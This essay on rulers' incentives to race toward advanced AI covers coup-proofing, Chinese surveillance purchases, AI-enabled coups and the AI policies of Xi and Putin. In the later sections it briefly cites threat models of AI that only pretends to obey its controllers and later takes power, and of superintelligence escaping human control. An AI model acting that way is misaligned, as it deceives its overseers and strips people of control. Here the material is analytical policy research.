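Most people with few years left to live care about someone who is likely to outlive them. Bostrom argues that the effects of such concern roughly cancel out across a population, because the old want AI delayed for their grandchildren's sake and the young want it sooner for their grandparents'. But they don't cancel out for one old ruler, because his family and friends are mostly younger than he is. In the five-year delay example, the deal lowers the 80-year-old's chance of survival by 14 percentage points and raises each 30-year-old's by 9. If he has two grandchildren of about 30 and cares about each four fifths as much as himself, he should accept the deal.

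Far more people care about their grandchildren than about all of humanity, and this may be the best reason to doubt that old rulers will take such large risks. But a ruler who wants his children to inherit his power may also want them to inherit a dominant country.

Concern for their place in history could lead leaders either to race or to be cautious. A leader who won't live to enjoy the gains from AI may still want to be remembered for them. Winning the race would bring fame, but so might a treaty that prevented a catastrophe, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to remember the leader responsible. Leaders have more reason to hurry when their term is about to end, because a successor will get much of the credit for whatever arrives later.

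Members of a political party usually expect it to outlive its leader. The younger members will have to fight the next election or run the next government, and most of them can wait five years for safer AI. They can restrain an impatient leader only if they can threaten his position, which is easier in a party that chooses its leaders regularly than in one whose members owe their careers to the leader.

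## Do rulers want AI to protect themselves at home?

An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's ruling party, tried to seize power and almost succeeded. A ruler who keeps his forces weak is safer from coups, but he may lose to rebels or a foreign army. AI could ease this problem by doing the work of soldiers, police and informers whose loyalty is uncertain. Rulers therefore have a reason to want AI, and that reason has little to do with foreign rivals. It could lead them to race or simply to buy whatever AI is available to them.

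### Guarding against the guards

*Coup-proofing* is what a ruler does to stop soldiers or officials from overthrowing him. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines how it worked in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Plotters in Arab states attempted 55 coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. But Hafez al-Asad, who seized power there in November 1970, still ruled when Quinlivan wrote.

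The three regimes used similar methods. They put relatives and members of their own tribe or sect in the positions a plotter would need to control. They built a second army that was better armed and better paid than the regular one. Several security agencies spied on the army and on each other. Oil revenue paid for much of this in Saudi Arabia and Iraq, while Syria, which had less oil, rewarded key people with import licences. All three regimes also trained their regular officers well. This can deter coups despite the apparent risk, because a skilled officer can see how much force he would need to beat the second army and how many people he would have to let into the plot.

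Trustworthy people are scarce, though. Asad's fellow Alawites, a religious minority, made up about 12% of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, there would be 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order by force in Northern Ireland took as many as 20. Saddam Hussein's tribe was only 0.1% of Iraq's population and, by the same method, could supply about 0.14 men per 1,000, so he had to rely on outsiders even for ordinary policing.

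Coup-proofing also weakens a country against foreign enemies. The second army holds key weapons and the main reserves, which are no use at the front if the ruler won't release them. Separate chains of command make it hard for the two armies to fight together. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) explains how well authoritarian armies fight by how they promote officers, train, organise command and share information. Regimes that face a serious threat of coups tend to choose practices that waste their military strength.

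Coup-proofing doesn't always make rulers much safer. *Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) cites several studies in which it made coups less likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reports that it delays coups but that rulers' risk of eventually falling to one stays high. These findings could both be right, because a ruler who faces less risk each year may also face it for more years. A 10% yearly risk over five years and a 2.5% yearly risk over twenty years each add up to about a 40% chance of being overthrown. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) also found that how well a measure works depends on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers, and a ruler may not know which group to fear.

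### What could machines replace?

With AI, a small group could police a large country. To match the Northern Irish ratio, each man in Saddam's tribe would have had to do the work of about 140 men. Software that monitors thousands of cameras at once could make up part of the difference, and armed robots could make up more. A ruler could also give obedient machines the best weapons and a single efficient command without worrying that their officers would turn on him.

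He would also be freer to give unpopular orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two ways security forces restrain governments. They can overthrow a government that harms them or their families, or stand aside while others do so, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints.

However, somebody has to build, update and run the machines. If one agency controls them all, its chief is in Kzar's position. The ruler could divide them among rival agencies, as Iraq did with its security services after 1973, but that would bring back duplicated work and divided command. AI would shift the problem of trust from thousands of soldiers to a few officials and engineers, who would be easier to watch but individually far more dangerous.

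Greater safety at home could make leaders more or less aggressive abroad. Some leaders pick fights abroad to distract people from trouble at home. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, expected coup-proofing to remove both the incentive and the ability to do this. A ruler protected by AI would also lack the incentive, but he might keep the ability because he would no longer need to weaken his army to be safe.

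### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that a government buys AI to control its own people, and that the AI works, comes from Chinese cities. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts. When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

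Unrest might still coincide with something else that leads police to spend, such as rapid growth. The researchers therefore looked at unrest that they could attribute to the weather, which police don't control. They combined local conditions, such as thunder and rain, with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The effect on purchases was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This matters for a regime's safety because, as Quinlivan notes, police desertions have long been a sign that an uprising is about to succeed.

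Showing that the technology prevents unrest is harder. Police buy facial recognition where people protest most, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether equally favourable weather for protests led to less unrest where police already had more of the technology. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought cameras, although cameras alone made no detectable difference.

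These estimates are less certain than the ones on purchases. The basic result for facial recognition alone is only just distinguishable from chance, and police chose where to install it, so those places may have differed from others in ways that affected unrest. General modernisation probably doesn't explain the result, because AI bought by other government departments had no such effect. Censorship might, since the unrest data come from news reports and authorities that watch people closely may also keep protests out of the news. But the results were similar for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike.

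The purchases also helped the industry. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a place with above-average unrest. Two years later, the firms were producing about 49% more software than before, including software for ordinary businesses, and were three times as likely to export. The regime buys AI to stay in power, and its spending helps the AI industry grow, a cycle the researchers call an "AI-tocracy". They don't believe that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Facial recognition is also a small part of AI, and these firms' success is weak evidence that police contracts help anyone build superintelligence.

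### A ruler can buy what he needs

Most governments that want this technology can buy it instead of inventing it. A follow-up paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Sellers came from 36 countries and buyers from 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy AI from China in years when they had unrest at home. They didn't buy more of other advanced Chinese technology in those years, which suggests they wanted control and not just modern equipment. Their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The AI may have contributed, or the rulers may have been increasing their control in several ways at once.

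The trade data contain no sign that these buyers needed to lead the world in AI. A president facing protests next month has more use for a working foreign system than for a national research programme that may take ten years. But an imported system gives its supplier influence. A foreign government could cut off updates or use the system to spy on the buyer, so a cautious ruler might pay more for a weaker system made at home.

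Domestic suppliers also carry a risk, because a state that hires a company to help watch its citizens has to trust the company to keep its internal documents secret. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) draws on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. A team at Vanderbilt University uncovered the documents in August 2025.

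### Ruling with fewer people

Facial recognition helps human police, but more advanced AI could replace many of the people a government depends on. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, so no one person holds all the power. If AI could do their jobs and obeyed only one leader, that leader could seize or keep power with almost no human support. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, and the leader could later discard even the people who had helped.

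Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a few people could gain sole access to the best AI, or secretly arrange for widely used systems to serve them. They were writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and stressed that the systems of 2025 fell far short of this. They do not expect AI to obey a leader in everything by default, because governments and companies will be under pressure to build systems that put the law first.

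AI could also make a government less dependent on its citizens' taxes. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. A state that relies on taxing ordinary people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Oil revenue weakens that reason, and the effect on citizens is known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a fully automated economy to weaken it further, because AI could do the work that oil states still need people for.

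Oil states differ in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that such differences arise largely because rulers who feared revolt built welfare states.

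Drago and Laine reply that AI will let autocrats detect and defeat such threats, so fear of revolt will no longer protect anyone. The Chinese evidence supports this only in part, because facial recognition reduced unrest without ending it. The oil comparison is also open to dispute, and the economist Paul Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial proposition". But the argument about AI depends only on rulers giving less attention to people they can safely ignore, so it can hold even if some oil states are well governed.

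*Gradual Disempowerment* extends this worry to governments that have no plan to repress anyone. It argues that states have served their citizens reasonably well partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each step may look like sensible modernisation, yet citizens end up with no way to influence the state. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar also told Zershaaneh Qureshi that such gradual changes could be as dangerous as a deliberate coup.

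In selectorate theory's terms, this shrinks the winning coalition. A general is in the coalition because his troops could remove the ruler. If machines replace the troops, the ruler can stop paying him. The remaining insiders would then find dominance more tempting, as in the earlier example of a trillion dollars in spoils.

The ruler's own willingness to race would hardly change. In the same example, a ruler who no longer had to give supporters a fifth of the spoils would race with about a 50% chance of winning instead of 51%, because victory would already make him so rich that another $200 billion would mean little to him. The greater danger is that nobody would be left to stop him. The 1,000 insiders would have blocked the race at a 70% chance of winning, but their reasons for doing so would not apply to machines.

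However, the coalition might not disappear entirely. If a ruler's safety came to depend on a few laboratory heads, chip suppliers and engineers, he would have to keep them happy. By Kaire's argument, such a small group, if united, might even restrain him better than a large one.

### Would safety at home require a race?

The answer depends on whether a ruler can get domestic security without AI dominance. In Forethought's example, a citizen would need about a 92% chance of winning to race. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the chance a ruler would need if safety from coups and uprisings were worth as much to him as a tenfold rise in wealth. The last column assumes that one victory in five leads to his overthrow, which leaves him as badly off as losing both the race and his security.

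| When the ruler has security at home | Odds needed to race | Odds needed if one victory in five leads to his overthrow |
|---|---|---|
| Only after achieving dominance | 74% | 92% |
| After dominance or under a deal, but not after defeat | 94% | No odds are good enough |
| Whatever happens in the race | 92% | No odds are good enough |

A ruler who can be secure at home only through AI dominance is much more willing to race than his citizens are. If a deal offers the same security, he is slightly more cautious than they are because he has more to lose. If he is safe at home whatever happens in the race, his wish for security doesn't affect whether he chooses to race.

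The last two rows are the realistic ones for the kind of surveillance that China sells. The software needs to recognise local faces, and it still works if another country has a better system. The first row could apply if a deal restricted AI so tightly that the ruler couldn't use it to police his own country. A treaty that limited only the most powerful systems would be much easier for an autocrat to accept than one that also banned his surveillance systems.

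A ruler might still worry about falling behind, because a foreign power with far better AI could break into his surveillance systems, help his opponents organise or turn his machines against him. If he relied on robots instead of soldiers, his personal safety would depend on the robots resisting such an attack. This is the best domestic reason for wanting AI close to the frontier, and it becomes stronger as he replaces more people with machines. But it is only a reason to avoid being far behind. An agreement that held back every country's most advanced systems would protect him as well as winning would, provided he trusted the others to keep it.

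The last column concerns the danger a dictator faces from his own AI project. A state that wants to win has to give its best researchers enormous resources and a good deal of secrecy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that if superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A dictator who had spent decades keeping his generals too weak to remove him would be giving someone more power than any of them had. He could put a loyal relative in charge, but few relatives are also leading AI researchers, and a less capable director would make the race harder to win.

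The AI might not obey. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption that makes a race tempting, that AI could overwhelm every rival, also makes losing control more likely. Such a system would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that people who seized power with AI that only pretended to serve them might later lose that power to the AI.

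*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that automation would leave many citizens unemployed and angry. It also argues that such regimes rely on loyalty and sacrifice, and that the loyalty of a machine would "in human terms, be no loyalty at all". But a ruler can do without sincere devotion if his machines reliably do what he wants. If they stopped obeying, however, he could not appeal to their honour or fear, and he might not find out that they were unreliable until he had dismissed the people who could have protected him from them.

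A ruler who thought carefully about his own safety would therefore want plenty of surveillance AI but be wary of superintelligence. Not every ruler will be so careful. One who expects a coup within months may accept a dangerous system, and another may wrongly believe that his scientists are loyal. The table's one-in-five risk is only an illustration, and a ruler who thought the risk was zero would ignore the last column.

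### Presidents and company heads

Elected governments buy surveillance technology too. Among the 100 largest economies in the trade data, strong democracies averaged 18.2 purchases, compared with 8.5 for weak democracies and autocracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems can enable authoritarianism, cites 2025 BBC reports on the British government adding more police vans with live facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the quality of elections when mature democracies imported Chinese systems. Courts, opposition parties and newspapers may explain this, and the finding covers only technology from 2021 and earlier.

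AI that could replace officials would be a more serious test. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it follow presidential instructions with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the president no longer needs them. Elections would still take place, at least at first, but the civil servants and soldiers who might refuse an order to ignore the result would be gone.

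Katzke and Futerman list this concentration of power among the reasons why the United States shouldn't race, since victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. That would harm citizens, but a president or company head who expects to be one of the few in control could see it as a benefit of winning. The argument therefore gives voters a good reason to oppose a race, but it is a less reliable reason to expect leaders to avoid one.

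Private companies build America's most advanced AI, and *AI-Enabled Coups* names the heads of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup. A president who removed every restriction to win the AI race could leave office with less power than the companies. Bringing the work under government control would reduce that risk, but it would concentrate the technology further, and a president from the other party might inherit that control.

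Uncertainty of this kind gives even powerful people a reason to accept limits. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that these systems obey the law, and that nobody personally direct enough of them to stage a coup. These measures are a kind of coup-proofing that protects a constitution instead of a ruler. Like Quinlivan's regimes, they divide force among groups that can check each other, and they could cause some of the same loss of military efficiency. Leaders in a close race would therefore be tempted to drop them.

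The history of oil states is somewhat encouraging for countries that are already democratic. The Intelligence Curse cites a finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway, a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, put its oil revenue into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If a few AI companies came to supply most government revenue, governments would have less need to please everyone else.

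Competition between countries could bring this about even if no leader wanted it. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze weapons, which only a small elite could have because they were scarce, and which were effective enough for that elite to dominate the battlefield. Iron was easier to get, so rulers could arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. If automated armies prove better than human ones, states may adopt them to keep up, and an elected leader could end up with far more power over citizens than anyone intended.

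## What do the leaders of China and Russia want from AI?

Neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin has to win a competitive election, and both have weakened the people around them who might oppose their decisions. Research on earlier dictators suggests that such leaders take larger risks. But both men lead countries that are behind in AI, which gives them good reasons to dislike a race, even if they would very much like to win one.

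### Dictators with and without a check

The political scientist Jessica Weeks sorts autocracies by whether anyone inside the regime can remove the leader and whether the people in charge are civilians or soldiers. In a *machine*, a civilian leader answers to a party or other civilian insiders. In a *junta*, an officer answers to fellow officers. A *boss* is a civilian who answers to nobody, and a *strongman* is the military equivalent. Bosses and strongmen run personalist regimes.

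Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders are no more belligerent overall than democracies. She argues that personalist regimes are more belligerent because nobody can reliably restrain an aggressive leader, and because the people who reach the top tend to be more willing to use force.

Her 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, also examined how conflicts ended. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) summarise the results in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, a set of reviews of the book. Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than machines and democracies to start military disputes and to lose. They were also far more likely to keep their jobs after a defeat. A ruler who can lose a war and stay in power risks little personally, so a smaller private prize is enough to make a gamble worthwhile for him.

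Goemans, one of the reviewers, pointed out that a regime's type rarely changes from one year to the next, so it can't explain why the same regime fights in one year and not in another. He also thinks insiders can push a leader into war. By his account, Argentina's General Galtieri feared in 1982 that the navy's commander would overthrow him if he didn't invade the Falkland Islands. Downes, another reviewer, added that Weeks assumes that the army obeys in civilian regimes, although generals can threaten a civilian leader too.

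Another reviewer, Alex Weisiger, noted that between 1945 and 2000 the four types covered 2,053 years of autocratic rule, counting each country separately, and left out 2,921. Many of the omitted years were years of upheaval, but others belonged to stable regimes such as Iran and the Gulf monarchies. More than 60% of the machine years came from communist states, which may have avoided risky wars because they expected their enemies to lose eventually without one. Weisiger's preliminary check went against that explanation.

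Weeks generally classed China after 1976 as a machine. In 2016, Reiter inferred that China was unlikely to start a dangerous dispute over Taiwan or the South China Sea, but that inference works only if someone in Beijing can still hold the leader to account.

### Who wanted the bomb?

Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a powerful technology that a ruler might seek for his own safety. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) examined which governments pursued them between 1946 and 2009. Earlier researchers had found little difference between democracies and autocracies, but Way and Weeks found a difference when they separated out personalist regimes. They used two existing lists of nuclear programmes. On one, personalist regimes were pursuing a bomb in 7% of their years in power, compared with 2.1% for all other governments. On the other, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%.

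The odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five or six times as high for personalist regimes as for others, even after Way and Weeks accounted for the possibility that personalist rulers live in more dangerous places or have more resources. To do so, they controlled for the number of neighbouring countries, material power and income, and left out countries with economies smaller than that of any state that had ever tried to get the weapons.

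Some of that gap may reflect incompetence. Libya pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting one, and each of those years counts towards the total. When Way and Weeks looked only at decisions to start a programme, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as other regimes to do so in a given year. This is a better guide to what rulers want, but it rests on only 15 or 17 programmes, depending on the list, and some versions of the result are not statistically significant at the usual level.

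They argue that coup-proofing leaves a ruler exposed to foreign attack. Nuclear weapons deter such attacks, and the scientists who build them can't stage a coup. The ruler also has few colleagues who could object to the cost. By one estimate, North Korea was spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2% of its GDP. The version of the article published in 2014 still emphasizes the regime's security.

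Dictators who want a bomb don't always get one. Way and Weeks expect the habits that ruin personalist armies to also slow nuclear programmes. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraq and Libya to explain why some dictators came close while others "failed spectacularly".

This history is a seriously flawed guide to AI because a few warheads can protect a ruler even if his rival has thousands. The rulers in the study could therefore get what they wanted without beating anybody. Their behaviour is evidence that personalist leaders will sacrifice a lot for protection, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would gamble for the power to dictate terms to everyone else.

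China and Russia also have nuclear weapons already, so they need advanced AI for protection only if a rival's AI could defeat their nuclear forces, perhaps by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by running a perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear this, while Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Another difference is that countries that seek nuclear weapons risk sanctions and isolation, which deters leaders who have to answer for the damage. No country has been sanctioned or isolated merely for training a large AI model, and the model is also useful in hospitals and factories. Almost every government wants AI, so personal rule probably has less effect on whether a country develops it than on how much danger the country accepts in doing so.

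### How personal is power in Moscow and Beijing?

Russia is the easier case. *An index of personal power*, which compares several datasets, shows that constraints on Russia's rulers grew after the Soviet Union broke up and began to shrink once Putin took office. Constitutional changes in 2020 allow him to remain president until 2036. Three days before he invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin had his senior officials stand up one by one on television and support his policy towards Ukraine's breakaway regions. When the head of foreign intelligence stumbled over his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly. Putin also issued Russia's national AI strategy by presidential decree in 2019 and revised it in 2024.

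China had gone further in limiting its leaders. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors built a system of collective leadership and regular succession to prevent another dictator. Shirk (2018) argues in *China in Xi's "New Era"* that Xi is taking the country back to personal rule. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. The limit never applied to the more powerful post of party leader, but Xi broke with recent practice by taking a third term in that post in October 2022. Shanaz (2026) also cites his appointment of loyalists to key positions and the addition of "Xi Jinping Thought" to the constitution.

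In January 2026, Xi removed General Zhang Youxia, China's most senior officer, and General Liu Zhenli. According to GIS Reports' *Xi’s power consolidation and military calculus*, this left the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, with only two members, Xi and the general responsible for fighting corruption.

Scholars disagree about what this means. The political scientist Minxin Pei says in Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China’s deferred succession question* that Xi has replaced collective leadership with "one-man rule". Others have argued that Xi still governs by balancing factions, as his predecessors did. An article in China Leadership Monitor examined the biographies of the purged officers and found more support for another motive, cleaning up corrupt parts of the army so that it would be ready for combat by 2027. Shanaz describes a debate over whether the purges,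 economic trouble and discontent in the party mean that Xi's position is weakening. Jamestown Foundation's *Late Stalinism in Beijing* cites the foundation's July 2025 judgment that his authority had not visibly eroded, though the system around him was under strain.

A purge can leave fewer senior people who dare to object, whether it is meant to prepare for war or to prevent a coup. If China has moved from a machine to a boss regime, Weeks's findings suggest a greater risk of war. The Strategy Bridge's *Fewer Checks, More Balancing* drew that conclusion in 2018, and GIS Reports argues that the recent purges have made an attack on Taiwan more likely, at least for a time. So far only Putin, who started Europe's largest war since 1945, fits the pattern well. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979.

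Even a dominant leader relies on others to run his country's AI industry. China's ministries, overseen by party commissions, write most of the rules, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build the leading models. Xi can overrule any of them, but he depends on them to tell him what the technology can do.

### Putin and the ruler of the world

On 1 September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". He added that he wouldn't want anyone to hold a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead, it would share the technology with the whole world, as it shares nuclear technology. People who believe that rulers crave dominance have quoted the first remark ever since, but they quote the rest of the answer less often.

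In later speeches, Putin returned to the danger of foreign AI. At a conference in Moscow in November 2023, he complained that Western models ignored Russian culture and that their dominance in Russia was unacceptable. In December 2024 he said that Russia had to take part on equal terms in the race to build "strong" AI, and promoted an AI alliance with the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. In November 2025 he presented home-grown language models as a matter of national sovereignty.

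Russia is a long way from equal terms with the leading AI countries. The British company Tortoise Media ranked it 31st out of 83 countries in its 2024 Global AI Index. Western sanctions restrict Russia's access to advanced chips, and its digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's IT workforce, left in 2022. On 1 January 2025, the Kremlin published Putin's order to the government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, to cooperate more closely with China.

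A ruler in that position has almost nothing to gain from a race. If Russia had a 1% chance of winning in Forethought's example, Putin would prefer to keep the 10 units his country starts with unless he valued dominance as much as 96 successive tenfold increases in wealth, which nobody does. His interest is in preventing anyone else from winning, or in making sure the winner can't threaten him.

That interest can still be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated control of nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating a launch as a precedent. A leader who expects a rival's AI to destroy his command centres might build something similar, even if he had no hope of dominance.

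### What Xi has told the party and the world

Xi was calling for China to lead in AI before the current boom. In a July 2017 plan, the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top officials, that China should be at the front in AI theory and occupy the high ground in its core technologies.

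Xi addressed the Politburo on AI again on 25 April 2025. According to the official account, he called for self-reliance and a national effort to master advanced chips and basic software. He told officials to face up to the gaps between China and the leaders, and to concentrate on practical applications. He also warned of unprecedented risks and said that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable. Superintelligence doesn't appear in the account. Three months later, he asked why every province had to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that he doesn't want to build AI as fast as possible at any cost.

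Abroad, Xi talks about sharing AI. In November 2024 he told the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, that AI shouldn't be a game for rich countries and rich people. In July 2025 his premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hopes to host in Shanghai. Xi took the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that November and described AI as a public good for the international community. An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China more say over the rules, so generosity and ambition could explain the proposal equally well.

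### Do the deeds match?

Chinese policy emphasizes using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models somewhat behind the best.

China's investment in AI is large but much smaller than America's. In January 2025 China set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index, although these figures leave out state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits. In a sample of the world's AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in early 2025 and China had 15%.

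China has also turned down some computing power. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. A government that expected a long contest might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on an American supplier later, though it might have bought every chip it could get if it were in a hurry to reach superintelligence.

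The newest evidence is China's proposal on 16 October 2026 to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some connected with models, agents and computing clusters, as reported by AsiaOne. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The controls could protect a future Chinese lead in AI. They could also give China leverage in negotiations with the United States, which has restricted chip exports to China since 2022.

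Chinese companies let anyone, including American competitors, download many of their best models, which is harder to reconcile with a plan for dominance. Releasing models this way is a sensible way for a company that is behind to win customers, and the state loses little by it while foreign rivals have better models. If Beijing began to keep its strongest models secret, that would be a more worrying sign of such a plan than any speech.

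### Two readings of China

One reading is that the 2017 plan and the talk of high ground are the public part of a drive for dominance. Its supporters can add that Chinese executives now discuss superintelligence openly. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described it as the goal of the company's AI work. They can also argue that leaders wouldn't give speeches about a secret programme.

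Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, by contrast doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, partly because they don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chips, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so it hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

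The second reading currently fits the evidence better. A country can be the main centre of innovation in a world where nobody dictates terms, just as Germany can lead in machine tools without ruling its customers. A crash programme would also need enormous numbers of chips, which China lacks. But China might behave differently if its supply of home-made chips grew and its gap with the United States shrank, and Rendall and colleagues say only that it does "not yet" appear bent on racing. They warn that American claims of a race could push Beijing into one.

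Forethought's example shows why a country that is behind might prefer a deal but race if nobody offers one. Suppose China has a one-in-four chance of winning. A citizen would then accept any guaranteed share above 10 units, which is what the country has today. Now suppose Xi values dominance so much that, at even odds, he would race instead of taking half of the 10,000-unit total. With a one-in-four chance, even he would settle for about 71 units, less than 1% of the total. Without a deal, though, a country that doesn't race is left with 1 unit. Any chance of winning is better than that, so a selfless leader would race too.

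So China might sprint towards superintelligence because Xi doesn't expect the United States to share, even if he doesn't want to rule the world.

These calculations could change if leaders misjudge the odds. Putin appears to have expected a quick victory in Ukraine, and officials who have watched their colleagues disappear have little reason to bring leaders bad news. If a Chinese leader's engineers wrongly tell him that China is far ahead, fairly ordinary vanity might be enough to make him race.

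### What speeches reveal about private payoffs

Leaders describe their aims as the nation's aims whether or not they also have private ones. Xi would call for self-reliance in chips whether he cared only about Chinese living standards or mainly wanted a place beside Mao in the history books. Speeches to officials are somewhat more informative than speeches to foreigners, because officials treat them as instructions. But foreigners also read the published accounts of Politburo sessions, and state media choose what to include in them.

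We can learn more about what rulers want from policies that help them at their citizens' expense. Since August 2023 Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which slows companies down and gives users a worse product. Putin's demand for Russian models also leaves users worse off, since foreign models would give them better answers. Some of this may be ordinary caution about relying on a hostile country's technology. Still, both leaders seem willing to give up some progress in AI to control what their citizens read, which fits their spending on surveillance. Control at home is the private payoff that is easiest to detect in their policies, and a ruler can have it without dominance abroad.

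Xi's response to an offer would be better evidence of what he wants than a speech. Suppose the United States proposed a generous division of AI's gains, on the condition that foreign inspectors could visit every large Chinese data centre, including those the police use. If Xi refused, he might be protecting military secrets that any Chinese government would protect. If he also refused a version that exempted military and police sites but limited China's most advanced models on the same terms as America's, there would be far fewer innocent explanations for his refusal.

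## Does the risk of extinction bring rulers' and citizens' interests together?

A ruler can keep the best prizes of victory for himself, but AI that escapes human control could remove him from power or kill him along with everyone else. Rulers and citizens would then share the worst outcome of a race. Even a selfish ruler would have a reason to be careful, as long as he wants to live and believes that racing might kill him.

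Physicists in America and Germany had a similar worry in 1942, that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction that would end life on Earth. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes two memoirs about it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Hitler disliked the thought of the earth under his rule turning into "a glowing star". If Speer is right, even Hitler saw that he would lose from such a disaster.

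But both men were writing years later, and Compton didn't stick to his first reaction. He decided to go ahead if the chance of disaster was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the physicists had the wrong model. For example, an early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated.

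### How bad must a catastrophe be to stop a race?

Many models of a dangerous AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In its model, teams can give up safety for speed, and the risk of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. The more the teams dislike each other winning, the more safety they give up.

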